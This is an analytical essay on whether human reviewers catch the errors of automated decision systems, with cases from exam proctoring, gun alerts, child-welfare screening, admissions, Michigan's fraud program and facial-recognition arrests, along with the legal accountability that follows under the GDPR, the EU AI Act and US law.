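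Such records can be difficult to get. In summer 2026, students suing the Lawrence district over Gaggle won an order for more than $113,000 in legal fees because the district had broken the state's open records law, according to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026). The case about the surveillance itself continues.

### Flags in online exams

Exam monitoring software records a student through a webcam and microphone and marks moments that look suspicious. A product sheet from ProctorU, an American company, lists face recognition, eye tracking, sound analysis and a video timeline that marks each incident. In the fully automated version, no one watched the exam live. An instructor was supposed to watch the flagged moments afterwards and decide whether the student had cheated. The AI Act treats such monitoring as high-risk, but American universities mostly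 set their own rules.

In May 2021 ProctorU stopped selling exam monitoring without human proctors. Schools and testing bodies were reviewing only about 11% of the sessions its software flagged, according to Meazure Learning's *ProctorU to Discontinue Exam Integrity Services That Rely Exclusively on AI* (2021). The company added that the software could flag students because they rubbed their eyes or a dog barked, and that a trained person would dismiss such flags at once.

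An audit at the University of Iowa found a similar figure, though accounts of it differ. ProctorU stated that faculty reviewed 14% of flagged sessions, while the digital rights group EFF says 14% of faculty members were analysing the results. EFF's version could mean that a few instructors reviewed everything and the rest nothing, in which case a student's protection would have depended on who taught the course.

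Time was part of the reason. ProctorU estimated that reviewing a 60-minute exam for a class of 150 could take nine hours. That is more than a working day, yet it allows only 3.6 minutes per student, too little to watch whole recordings. ProctorU had a commercial interest in these findings because it sells live proctoring, but they also exposed a failing in a service it had been selling.

The 11% figure doesn't establish EFF's conclusion that universities were punishing students, perhaps most of the time, on the basis of flags nobody had checked. An instructor who never opens a recording may also never accuse anyone, and ProctorU's chief executive, Scott McFarland, called the practice "record-and-ignore". An ignored flag harms nobody, except perhaps honest students competing with a cheat. A penalty based on an unopened recording is much worse, and would in effect be a solely automated decision.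 To find out how common such penalties were, a university would have to compare its misconduct cases with its records of who had watched which recordings.

A live proctor can immediately dismiss an alert caused by a barking dog, or tell a student to put a phone away before a minor breach leads to an accusation. But ProctorU's live service also notifies proctors of suspected cheating, so the software still influences where they look. A proctor who has never met a student may not know that she looks away from the screen because of a disability. The instructor might know this, which is a reason to keep a second review before any penalty, and there is time for one because exam results don't have to be decided within minutes.

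### What two minutes of delay costs

A gun alert puts pressure on the reviewer. Suppose a district receives 10,000 alerts over several years, and 50 of them show a real gun. The district can send armed police to every alert, or first have somebody spend two minutes reviewing each one. Suppose the reviewer dismisses 98% of the false alerts and mistakenly dismisses 2% of the real ones.

| | Police go at once | Two-minute review first |
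|---|---|---|
| Armed responses to false alerts | 9,950 | 199 |
| Responses to real guns | 50, without delay | 49, each two minutes late |
| Real guns dismissed | 0 | 1 |

Review avoids 9,751 needless armed responses, but it adds 98 minutes of delay in total and misses one gun. People will weigh these differently, and two minutes is a long time if someone is already shooting. But most guns that a camera finds will be in a waistband or a bag, and every needless armed response carries some risk that an officer shoots a child. Police who had answered thousands of false calls would probably also stop hurrying.

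Whether to review alerts before acting depends heavily on how many are real. If half of the 10,000 were, the same review would prevent 4,900 needless responses, but it would also delay 4,900 necessary ones and wrongly dismiss 100 real guns. Acting at once would then seem much more sensible. The same can be true of a single alert when a second sign of danger, such as a gunshot or a call from a frightened teacher, makes it more likely to be real.

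Officers can also set off during the review, so that it doesn't delay them if the gun is real. Police reached Kenwood six minutes after the principal's call, and the district's review had taken about two. If they had left at 7:04 and taken the same time, the cancellation could have turned them back about four minutes before they arrived.

This only works if the cancellation reaches the patrol car, which didn't happen in Baltimore County. The police could reverse the default, so that officers drive to the school but don't approach anyone until a reviewer confirms the alert. In Baum and Laux's terms, this replaces a switch with a gate. A lost message would then leave officers waiting outside. That is the better mistake when nearly all alerts are false, but it would be terrible if the gun were real, so the police could reasonably let officers go in without confirmation if they heard shots or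 the reviewer hadn't answered within a minute or two.

Acting on an alert before anyone reviews it is easiest to defend when waiting could cost a life, the first step does little harm if the alert is false, and someone with the power to stop what follows starts the review immediately. Starting the drive to a school meets that test, and so does phoning a parent at midnight about a message that sounds suicidal. Pointing guns at a student fails it because the harm is done before anyone can review the alert. A school could hide a suspect photograph and keep a copy until someone has looked at it. Staff can usually read the chat lines before a threatening message in less than a minute, and an exam flag can wait until the student has finished.

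## How often reviewers catch the machine's errors

Reviewers can add more errors than they remove, as the earlier example of 10,000 applications showed. The same calculation works for any system. If the software gets a share e of cases wrong, and the reviewer catches a share d of the wrong results but overturns a share f of the right ones, the final error rate is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

Suppose the machine gets 5% of cases wrong, and the reviewer corrects half of those errors but overturns 4% of the right results. The errors the reviewer misses make up 2.5% of all cases, and the errors the reviewer adds make up 3.8%, so review raises the error rate from 5% to 6.3%. If the reviewer overturned only 1% of the right results, the rate would fall to about 3.5%.

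Review lowers the error rate only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, which becomes harder as the software improves. When there are only two possible outcomes, such as match or no match, more than half of all overrides must be correct.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias takes two forms. In an omission error, a person does nothing because the system raised no alert. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people discount a system's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still does better than they do. Automation bias lowers d and algorithm aversion raises f, so warning reviewers about one may make the other worse.

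De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that most evidence of automation bias comes from tasks such as flying and medical diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover. Algorithm aversion appears more in forecasts of what people will do. If this pattern holds, an officer comparing two faces would tend to trust the software too much, and an admissions reader would tend to trust it too little. The pattern is only rough, since the Durham police officers who frequently followed a program's rating were using a forecast of reoffending.

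Green reaches the most sweeping negative conclusion about reviewers, that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably oversee automated systems. He surveyed policies that restricted solely automated decisions, 14 that emphasised human discretion and seven that required human involvement to be "meaningful". None required an agency to test, before using a system, whether people could oversee it.

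Part of his evidence comes from experiments he ran with Chen, in which people made predictions with the help of a risk score. The score could make their predictions more accurate, but they typically misjudged when to depart from it. They also used it in racially biased ways. In later experiments on simulated pretrial decisions, seeing a risk score led people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. The participants did not notice this effect, which makes it harder to correct than a simple mistake. An admissions reader who sees a predicted grade might likewise start to care more about grades without deciding to.

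Green also cites the 2019 study of London's live face recognition, in which officers judged matches correct at about three times the true rate. Those error rates are out of date, but the later figures don't show whether officers have become better at judging doubtful matches.

Much of the laboratory work is also dated. The experiments Green relies on mostly tested simple scores and older forms of automation, while today's systems are often more accurate and can write a fluent justification. There is little reason to think these changes have made people better at noticing errors. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks. Combining people and AI reduced performance when the AI was better than the people and improved it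 otherwise.

A person and a system working together can do worse than the better of the two alone and still do better than the person alone, so a university replacing unaided readers might still gain. But that result counts against the common assumption that adding a reviewer to a good system can only make it safer.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also catch errors at different rates for different people if they show selective adherence, which means following a system's advice when it fits a stereotype and ignoring it otherwise. In two experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They showed no sign of automation bias, since they followed the prediction no more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of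 poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between algorithmic and human advice.

An average catch rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose a quarter of applicants belong to a minority, and a reviewer catches 20% of the wrongly low scores given to minority applicants but 60% of those given to everyone else. If wrongly low scores are equally common in both groups, the overall catch rate, d, is 50%, but the reviewer is twice as likely to miss a wrongly low score when the applicant belongs to the minority (80% versus 40%).

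Field studies have found that human discretion can increase or reduce racial disparities. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges overrode the recommended bail terms in favour of harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Cheng and colleagues found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% difference between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated, and that child welfare workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. An institution therefore has to compare overrides across groups to find out whether its reviewers reduce bias or add to it.

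### Call screeners who overrode a faulty score

Allegheny County also supplied the main evidence in favour of reviewers. When somebody reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has helped by scoring each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will later be reported again or placed outside the home. If the placement score reaches 18, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

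After the launch, the county discovered that database queries were wrongly returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers did. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

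The workers were making real decisions, and nobody had told them to look for errors, so the finding is more relevant to public bodies than most laboratory results. But the errors were often mild, and the study measured them against the recalculated score, not against what happened to the child. The study is good evidence that workers didn't blindly follow the score they were shown, but weaker evidence that their decisions were right.

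The workers' sources of information probably mattered a lot. They had listened to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they might know facts that were missing from the tool's calculation. An analyst checking a face match has the same two photographs as the software, and the exam board officers who checked England's 2020 grades had no student's work in front of them. Neither can safely be expected to do as well as the call workers.

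### Two scores for the same applicant

The closest evidence on admissions comes from a field experiment at a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 cycle. Lee and colleagues tested whether an applicant's chances depended on which score officers saw. They trained two models on slightly different years of past decisions and randomly chose which model's score, from 1 to 10, to show beside the full application. The models were similar in accuracy because showing officers a score known to be worse would have been unfair to applicants.

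The two models gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants, or 73%, so most applicants' scores depended on a technical choice that had nothing to do with them. Among those applicants, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points had a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance.

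Lee and colleagues conclude that officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which score they saw. That is a fair reading of the average, but the experiment does not rule out a modest effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of about 1.1. When only 4% of applicants get in, a rise of 1.1 points would mean over a quarter more offers.

The experiment also didn't test whether officers catch errors, because there is no agreed right answer about whom to admit. Both models were trained on the same university's past decisions, so they could share an error that comparing their scores would not reveal. Still, officers who read the whole file and faced no score threshold seem to have kept their own judgement. That is reassuring about their arrangement, but less so about an office that gives low-scoring files only a quick check.

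Other field evidence suggests that scores influence experienced officials less than laboratory work implies. In a randomised trial that Lee and colleagues cite, giving judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions. This counts against automation bias, but it also raises doubts about the score's usefulness, since a score can improve decisions only by changing them.

### Recent tests with known errors

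To measure d and f directly, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates videos of teaching. Experts checked its ratings, including some that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly doubted 10% of the correct ratings.

At those rates, review would reduce errors only if the software were wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. If it were wrong 5% of the time and somebody acted on every doubt, the error rate would rise to 12.3%. In the study, planted errors made up about a quarter of the individual ratings the experts gave, so acting on their doubts would have reduced errors. Reviewers presumably look harder when they expect one mistake in four than when they expect one in a hundred, so the catch rate in a real office might be lower.

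Reviewers who rightly doubt the software's result may still not correct it. After seeing the AI's output, experts revised their own ratings 21% of the time when the output contained a planted error and 17% of the time when it was correct. Keeping one's rating is sensible if it was already right. But if the software's result takes effect unless somebody changes it, an error stands when the reviewer keeps her doubt to herself.

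Reviewers' confidence is also a poor sign of their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. Users missed small but important errors when they read a long record of the agent's steps. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, users found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

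All these tests are limited because somebody who spends an hour looking for errors in an experiment may behave quite differently after six months of approving refusals. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research on overseeing AI consists largely of theory and of controlled studies that use artificial checking tasks.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan offers the closest thing to a large comparison of decisions made with and without human involvement. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a computer program to identify benefit fraud and set penalties. The program decided some cases alone and referred others to an investigator. After the system became a scandal, the agency reviewed both groups of cases. The cases involved benefits rather than admissions or security, but few public bodies have published such figures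 on their own decisions.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results:

| How the agency originally decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Program, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported an earlier and better-known figure, that the system had been wrong 93% of the time, but this came from a review of only some of the cases.

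Involving a person appears to have nearly halved the rate of false accusations, but the rate was still very high. The state later withdrew 44% of the accusations in cases that an investigator had looked at, or at least received. Michigan therefore illustrates both kinds of failure, since the first group of cases had no reviewer and many in the second had an ineffective one.

The comparison can't show how much difference the investigators made, because nobody assigned cases to them at random. Suppose that 85% of the accusations in both groups were false at the start, and that investigators never dropped a true one. To bring the false share down to 44% of the remaining accusations, they would have had to catch 86% of the false ones, about twice the rate of the experts in *EduPanel*. It seems more likely that the cases the program referred were different from the start.

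The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes these cases as later involving both staff and contact with the claimant. Asking claimants what happened may have helped more than having an official review the file. The final figures leave out 4,955 cases already settled on appeal, and the agency did not publish how those cases divided between the two groups.

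In most of the reversed cases, according to the agency, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to defraud anyone. They still owed the money, and the error was in penalizing them for fraud.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had by then reviewed 14,454 of the cases with some human involvement and reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and treated the result as proof that the person had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. The agency then dropped such cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Employers often failed to supply one, so some of the claimants whose cases were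 dropped may really have been working.

Without the wage-averaging cases, the agency would have reversed only about 13% of the decisions it had reviewed by then. Most of the errors came from the agency's own rule, so an investigator who applied it correctly could not have caught them. Another 15% of the reversals followed new information from claimants, and 7.5% were based on documents that had arrived after the original decision. A reviewer with more time, or more willingness to telephone people, might have prevented some of these reversals.

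### What helps a reviewer

Some experimental evidence supports having reviewers make a provisional judgement before they see the software's, as Virginia Tech's essay readers do. Green describes this as promising and cites two studies in which it improved results. It should reduce automation bias, because reviewers have their own opinion to compare with the score. However, they have to do the whole job, so the institution gives up most of the time it hoped to save. It is also harder to do with alerts, because the reviewer knows that the software has already found something suspicious. A monitoring centre could address this by mixing in pictures that raised no alert and not telling staff which were which.

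The case for limiting reviewers' workload is strong in principle, but nobody has established what the limit should be. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of three people 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to check borderline marks or the kinds of answer on which the AI seemed weak. That is probably a better use of 20 minutes, but it leaves out answers that the AI marked confidently and wrongly.

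Boredom may matter as much as speed. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students. The required workload was only five conversations a week, but the tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, but no interface change removed their doubt about whether the comments had any effect. The university used their feedback to update the assistant only once. A study of eight tutors on one course can't establish a general rule, but an admissions office could easily tell its readers what became of their overrides.

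Reviewers also need to be able to override a result without facing extra work or blame. The evidence on this is thin. The call workers in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval, so such a requirement doesn't always stop a justified override. Green lists written justifications and supervisor approval among the measures that agencies already use but researchers should still evaluate. The risk is that only reviewers who disagree with the system have to do extra work, as in Nevada's plan for unemployment rulings. A university could also ask reviewers for a short reason when they accept a result, in a random sample of cases. It would also have to avoid blaming reviewers for every override that turned out badly.

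Explaining the software to reviewers has often failed to help them catch its errors. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones, and another in which a more transparent model made errors harder to detect. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Most of these results predate today's language models, whose explanations are more readable and so may be more persuasive, whether or not they are correct.

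Software that helps people find the evidence has done better. A court may give a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond, but somebody has to check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that pointed reviewers to the relevant passages. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and reviewers spent over 25% less time on each requirement and made 48% fewer errors when checking debtors' addresses. They could open the document and see whether the address was there, which is much easier than judging whether an account of a model's reasoning is sound. A similar tool could help reviewers check grades on a transcript, but probably not judge the quality of an essay.

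### Testing whether the review works

An institution can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting cases with known errors among the real ones, as *EduPanel* did. An admissions office could change a grade in a copied file and see whether the reader noticed that the resulting score was wrong. It would need a reliable way to remove these files before anyone received a decision.

A test with planted errors has to be fairly large. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. The institution also needs to measure how often reviewers overturn correct results, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. In a sample of 500 correct results, a wrongful override rate of 1% would produce about five overrides and a rate of 4% about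 20, a large enough difference to tell the two rates apart.

A log of overrides is cheaper, but easy to misread. In the example with a 5% error rate, the harmful reviewer overrode 6.3% of results and the helpful one about 3.5%, though both caught the same number of mistakes. A regulator who took frequent overrides as proof of real review would prefer the worse reviewer. Green similarly objects to guidance that treats constant agreement as a warning sign, arguing that if a system needs a great many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. The log becomes useful when someone re-examines a sample of the overrides, without knowing who made them, and counts how many were right. It can also show whether reviewers overturn results more often for some groups than for others.

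The law does not yet require such tests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways auditors might check compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The first is a checklist of questions such as whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. The second is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect and correct bad outputs.

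A checklist is cheap and would identify an institution that had trained nobody, but an office could tick every box and still approve every wrong result. Experiments measure whether reviewers catch errors, but they need specialist staff, may not carry over from one workplace to another, and may have to be repeated whenever the software or the personnel change. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the checklist's results are unclear. This is a reasonable compromise for a small college buying a tool to sort transcripts. For a police force using face recognition, even a clear checklist result shouldn't be enough, because reviewers could still be missing errors.

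Both methods are harder to use where there is no agreed right answer. An auditor can plant a false face match more easily than an unfair rejection from a competitive course. The best available test in admissions may be to plant factual mistakes and, separately, to submit pairs of files that differ only in an irrelevant detail, as Collier did at St George's.

Without any such evidence, an institution that advertises its reviewers may be doing what Wilson and colleagues call "humanwashing". The word is modelled on "greenwashing" and means mentioning a human mainly to make a system look good. They advise asking what effect the person is supposed to have and whether any work demonstrates it. These are useful questions to put to a supplier, although a lack of published evidence doesn't prove that reviewers are useless, since many offices have never measured how often their reviewers catch errors.

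### Approving the system before anyone uses it

Green's proposal for institutional oversight would put the burden of proof on the agency, which must first explain in writing why the decision should involve an algorithm. Some uses would be banned however accurate the algorithm became, and Green wants a ban on police face recognition. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

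Software could do most of the work where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, as might be true of allocating school places by distance. People should decide alone where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. In the remaining cases, such as a selective university with a good scoring tool, people would decide by default, with software added only if research showed that it helped.

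If the agency plans to rely on reviewers, it must also show that they can do the job. Green suggests running experiments first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who will use the system. The agency would keep monitoring overrides after the launch. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the agency's report and could refuse permission. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

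Council approval would be slow and expensive, and a council may be no better than an agency at reading a technical report. It also leaves individual cases unreviewed, which is the more basic objection. A council could approve an excellent system that still confuses two applicants with the same name. Green doesn't want to abolish reviewers, but he warns that too much human involvement could make a trustworthy system worse. He also doubts the value of review on request, because the people affected may lack the means or knowledge to ask for it.

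Michigan's reversals suggest that public review of a program and human review of individual files would each catch errors the other would miss. An agency that had to defend quarterly wage averaging in public before using it might have learned that the method couldn't show who had worked in a given week. An investigator handling one file at a time was unlikely to change that rule. But public approval of the program would not have helped a claimant whose documents reached the agency a week late, because someone still had to read them.

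## Who answers for a wrong decision

When a reviewing official approves a wrong decision, the person it harmed can blame the official, the public body that employs the official, the company that supplied the software, or the minister or governing board that allowed its use. Whom they should pursue depends partly on the outcome they want.

### Four senses of accountability

Accountability can mean explaining a decision, correcting it, compensating the person it harmed, or being punished for it. One often comes without the others. Detroit paid compensation for a wrongful arrest but did not admit liability. England's government corrected the 2020 exam grades within four days, yet the minister responsible kept his job for another year.

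| | Reviewer | Public body | Supplier | Minister or governing board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | Describes what they looked at and why they agreed | Gives the person reasons | Tells the public body how the system works and what tests found | Says publicly why the body uses the system |
| Correct | Changes the result, if they have the power | Reopens the case and looks for similar ones | Repairs the software | Changes the policy or ends it |
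| Compensate | Rarely pays personally | Usually pays | May reimburse the public body, and sometimes owes the victim directly | Provides the money |
| Be punished | Faces discipline, or occasionally a lawsuit | Pays a fine, where the law allows one | Pays a fine or loses the contract | Resigns or loses office |

Explanation matters most at the start, because without it the person can't tell which of the others to ask for. American police also need an explanation before they can act. *Plausible Cause*, an article in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, argues that probable cause is a duty on police to account for their decisions and has little to do with statistics. Police must be able to say why the facts suggest wrongdoing, and a judge must be able to examine that explanation. On this view, a detective who can say only that the software produced a match has not given a reason for an arrest, however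 accurate the software is.

### What the public body owes

The public body has the widest duties because it chose the system and made the decision. It is normally the controller under the GDPR, meaning the body that decides why and how to use personal data.

Anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation, including for distress. In 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-300/21 that a breach alone is not enough, though the damage need not be serious. If a university and its software company are both legally responsible for the same damage, an applicant can claim the full amount from either, and the two can settle their shares afterwards. Proving what she lost is harder, because if a careful reader would also have refused her, the unlawful procedure may have caused her little more than distress.

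Under the AI Act, the public body is usually also the deployer, so it must staff and monitor the system. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, though EU or national law can make exceptions.

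Article 86 of the EU AI Act doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it also helps applicants whom Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out. But it gives them only a right to an explanation. They would need some other rule, such as an appeal procedure, to have the decision changed. The right will probably be of little use until the Act's high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

The AI Act's largest fines are €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited uses such as emotion recognition in schools. Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3%. None of the money goes to the victim. People can complain to the national market surveillance authority, but the Act gives them no right to compensation.

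Like the GDPR, the Act lets each member state decide how far to fine its own public authorities. Under the GDPR, German federal law exempts public authorities from data protection fines, while the Dutch regulator fined the country's tax administration €3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The argument for the exemption is that a fine on a school takes money from its pupils, who did nothing wrong. That is a fair objection to large fines, but an exempt authority has less to lose by ignoring the rules than a private company using the same software. An order to stop using the system is often the better penalty for a public body, since it ends the harm without taking money from the pupils, though it may slow the service.

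### Why an officer's check did not protect South Wales Police

South Wales Police used live face recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice, in a Cardiff shopping street and at a defence exhibition. He was not on a watchlist and nobody stopped him, but he challenged the whole practice. In August 2020 he won on three of his five grounds, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020).

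The rules left officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist. The force's data protection assessment was deficient because it assumed that the cameras did not infringe the right to private life. The force had also failed to properly consider whether the software might discriminate. The court rejected Bridges's argument that the cameras were disproportionate, because it thought their potential benefits were great and their effect on him was minor.

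The discrimination ground matters most for human review. Under the Equality Act 2010, a British public authority must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The lower court had been impressed by a "human failsafe", which required two people, including at least one police officer, to decide to act on the match before anyone approached a passer-by.

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) gives three reasons why having officers check matches was not enough. The equality duty concerns how an authority adopts a policy, so a safeguard in individual cases does not discharge it. People also make mistakes, particularly when identifying strangers. Finally, checking matches did not address the complaint that the force had never found out whether its software was biased. An officer can correctly reject a false match of a black woman without learning how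 often the software wrongly flags black women.

The force also relied on a constable's analysis of 290 alerts, 208 of them false. He saw no sign of bias. Of the false alerts, 124 concerned men and 84 concerned women, but he didn't know how many men and women had walked past. Suppose 100,000 people did. If half were women, the software wrongly flagged about one man in 400 and one woman in 600. If only a quarter were women, it wrongly flagged about one man in 600 and one woman in 300. So the same 208 errors could point to a bias against either sex. The force could not recover the missing figures because, to protect privacy, it had deleted the faces that produced no alert. To check for bias, it would have needed a separate test on people whose sex and ethnicity it knew.

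The manufacturer said it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on a wide range of ethnic groups, but would not release the details because it considered them commercially sensitive. The court found the refusal understandable but held that it did not excuse the public authority, which cannot delegate its equality duty. In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) treat the case as being about whether the government or the person affected must test an algorithm for discrimination. The court seems right to have put that duty on the government, since a passer-by has no access to the software. The ruling also gives public bodies a reason to insist on test results before they sign a contract.

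The court in Bridges noted that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased. It declared that the force had acted unlawfully but awarded no damages. The equality duty covers only procedure, so a force might well comply if it tested its software, found a small difference between groups and decided after serious thought to use it anyway.

### The detective in Kentucky

Bridges sued an institution, but in the United States people often sue the individual officer. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when somebody presented the check. He is suing the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

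On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also held that qualified immunity does not protect the detective at this stage.

People can sue state and local officials for damages for violating their constitutional rights. But under qualified immunity, a doctrine the US Supreme Court created, an official is immune unless the law was already so clear that any reasonable official would have known the conduct was unlawful. Courts usually look for an earlier case with similar facts. Supporters say that officials need fair warning and could not do their jobs if every doubtful decision risked a lawsuit. Cushing, in *qualified immunity*, a series of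 posts on the news site Techdirt, objects that courts demand an almost identical precedent. He quotes Don Willett, a federal appeals judge, who compared the doctrine to Catch-22 because claimants must cite precedents while courts set fewer of them.

New technology makes that problem worse, because the first officer to misuse a tool can say that no court has ruled on it. Kilmer argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Meredith's ruling suggests an answer to that argument. If the relevant rule is that an arrest needs probable cause, the rule was clear long before face recognition existed, and a new kind of weak evidence doesn't make it unclear.

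A warrant would normally help the detective, Kilmer, because a judge had approved the arrest. But Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that no judge would have issued it if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer's personal risk therefore comes partly from his incomplete explanation. A reviewer who tells the next person how weak the evidence is may be safer than one who hides it, which gives reviewers a useful incentive to disclose weaknesses.

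The ruling came early in the case, on a motion to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so Kilmer could still win by showing that he had other evidence. Other judges do not have to follow the ruling.

A case from Detroit shows how little extra evidence may be enough. Police used gas station video to search for a carjacking suspect, then put a photograph of Porcha Woodruff in a line-up, and the victim picked her. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest and jailing "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed the claim against the officer, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that probable cause was lacking, and the officer did not immediately know of anything that ruled her out. The parties had already agreed to drop the city as a defendant, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting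 Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

Osorio alleges that the detective had only a match, while Woodruff's case involved a match and a witness. A witness who picks out a lookalike chosen by software adds much less than an independent witness would, as the New York arrest of Trevis Williams showed. If courts treat a match plus a witness as probable cause, the threat of a lawsuit will push detectives to hold a line-up but may not make them look for an alibi. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* describes a match followed by a line-up in Robert Dillon's case too, so his suit raises the same problem.

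Suing the city instead is difficult. Under US federal civil rights law, the claimant must trace the violation to the city's own policy, custom or failure to train; it is not enough that an employee broke the law. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence's policy already treated face recognition as only a source of leads. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), revised after his arrest, states that face recognition doesn't by itself establish probable cause. So a sensible written rule can protect the city and leave the detective as the only defendant, even if the department never checked whether anyone followed it.

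### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit police wrongly accused Robert Williams of shoplifting after a face recognition match, and he sued both the detective and the city. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, his suit alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by omitting information from the warrant application, and that the city had no policy on face recognition and had not trained its officers in the technology's dangers. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*).

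More unusually, the settlement imposes duties on the police department, which are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Police may run facial recognition searches only for suspects in certain violent crimes and home invasions, so a detective could not now search for a shoplifter. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on each lead, and two commanding officers must approve in writing before police make an arrest based on it. A match plus a line-up is never enough for an arrest, and a supervisor may not allow a photo line-up until there is independent evidence against the suspect. These last two rules would have blocked the sequence that led to Woodruff's arrest.

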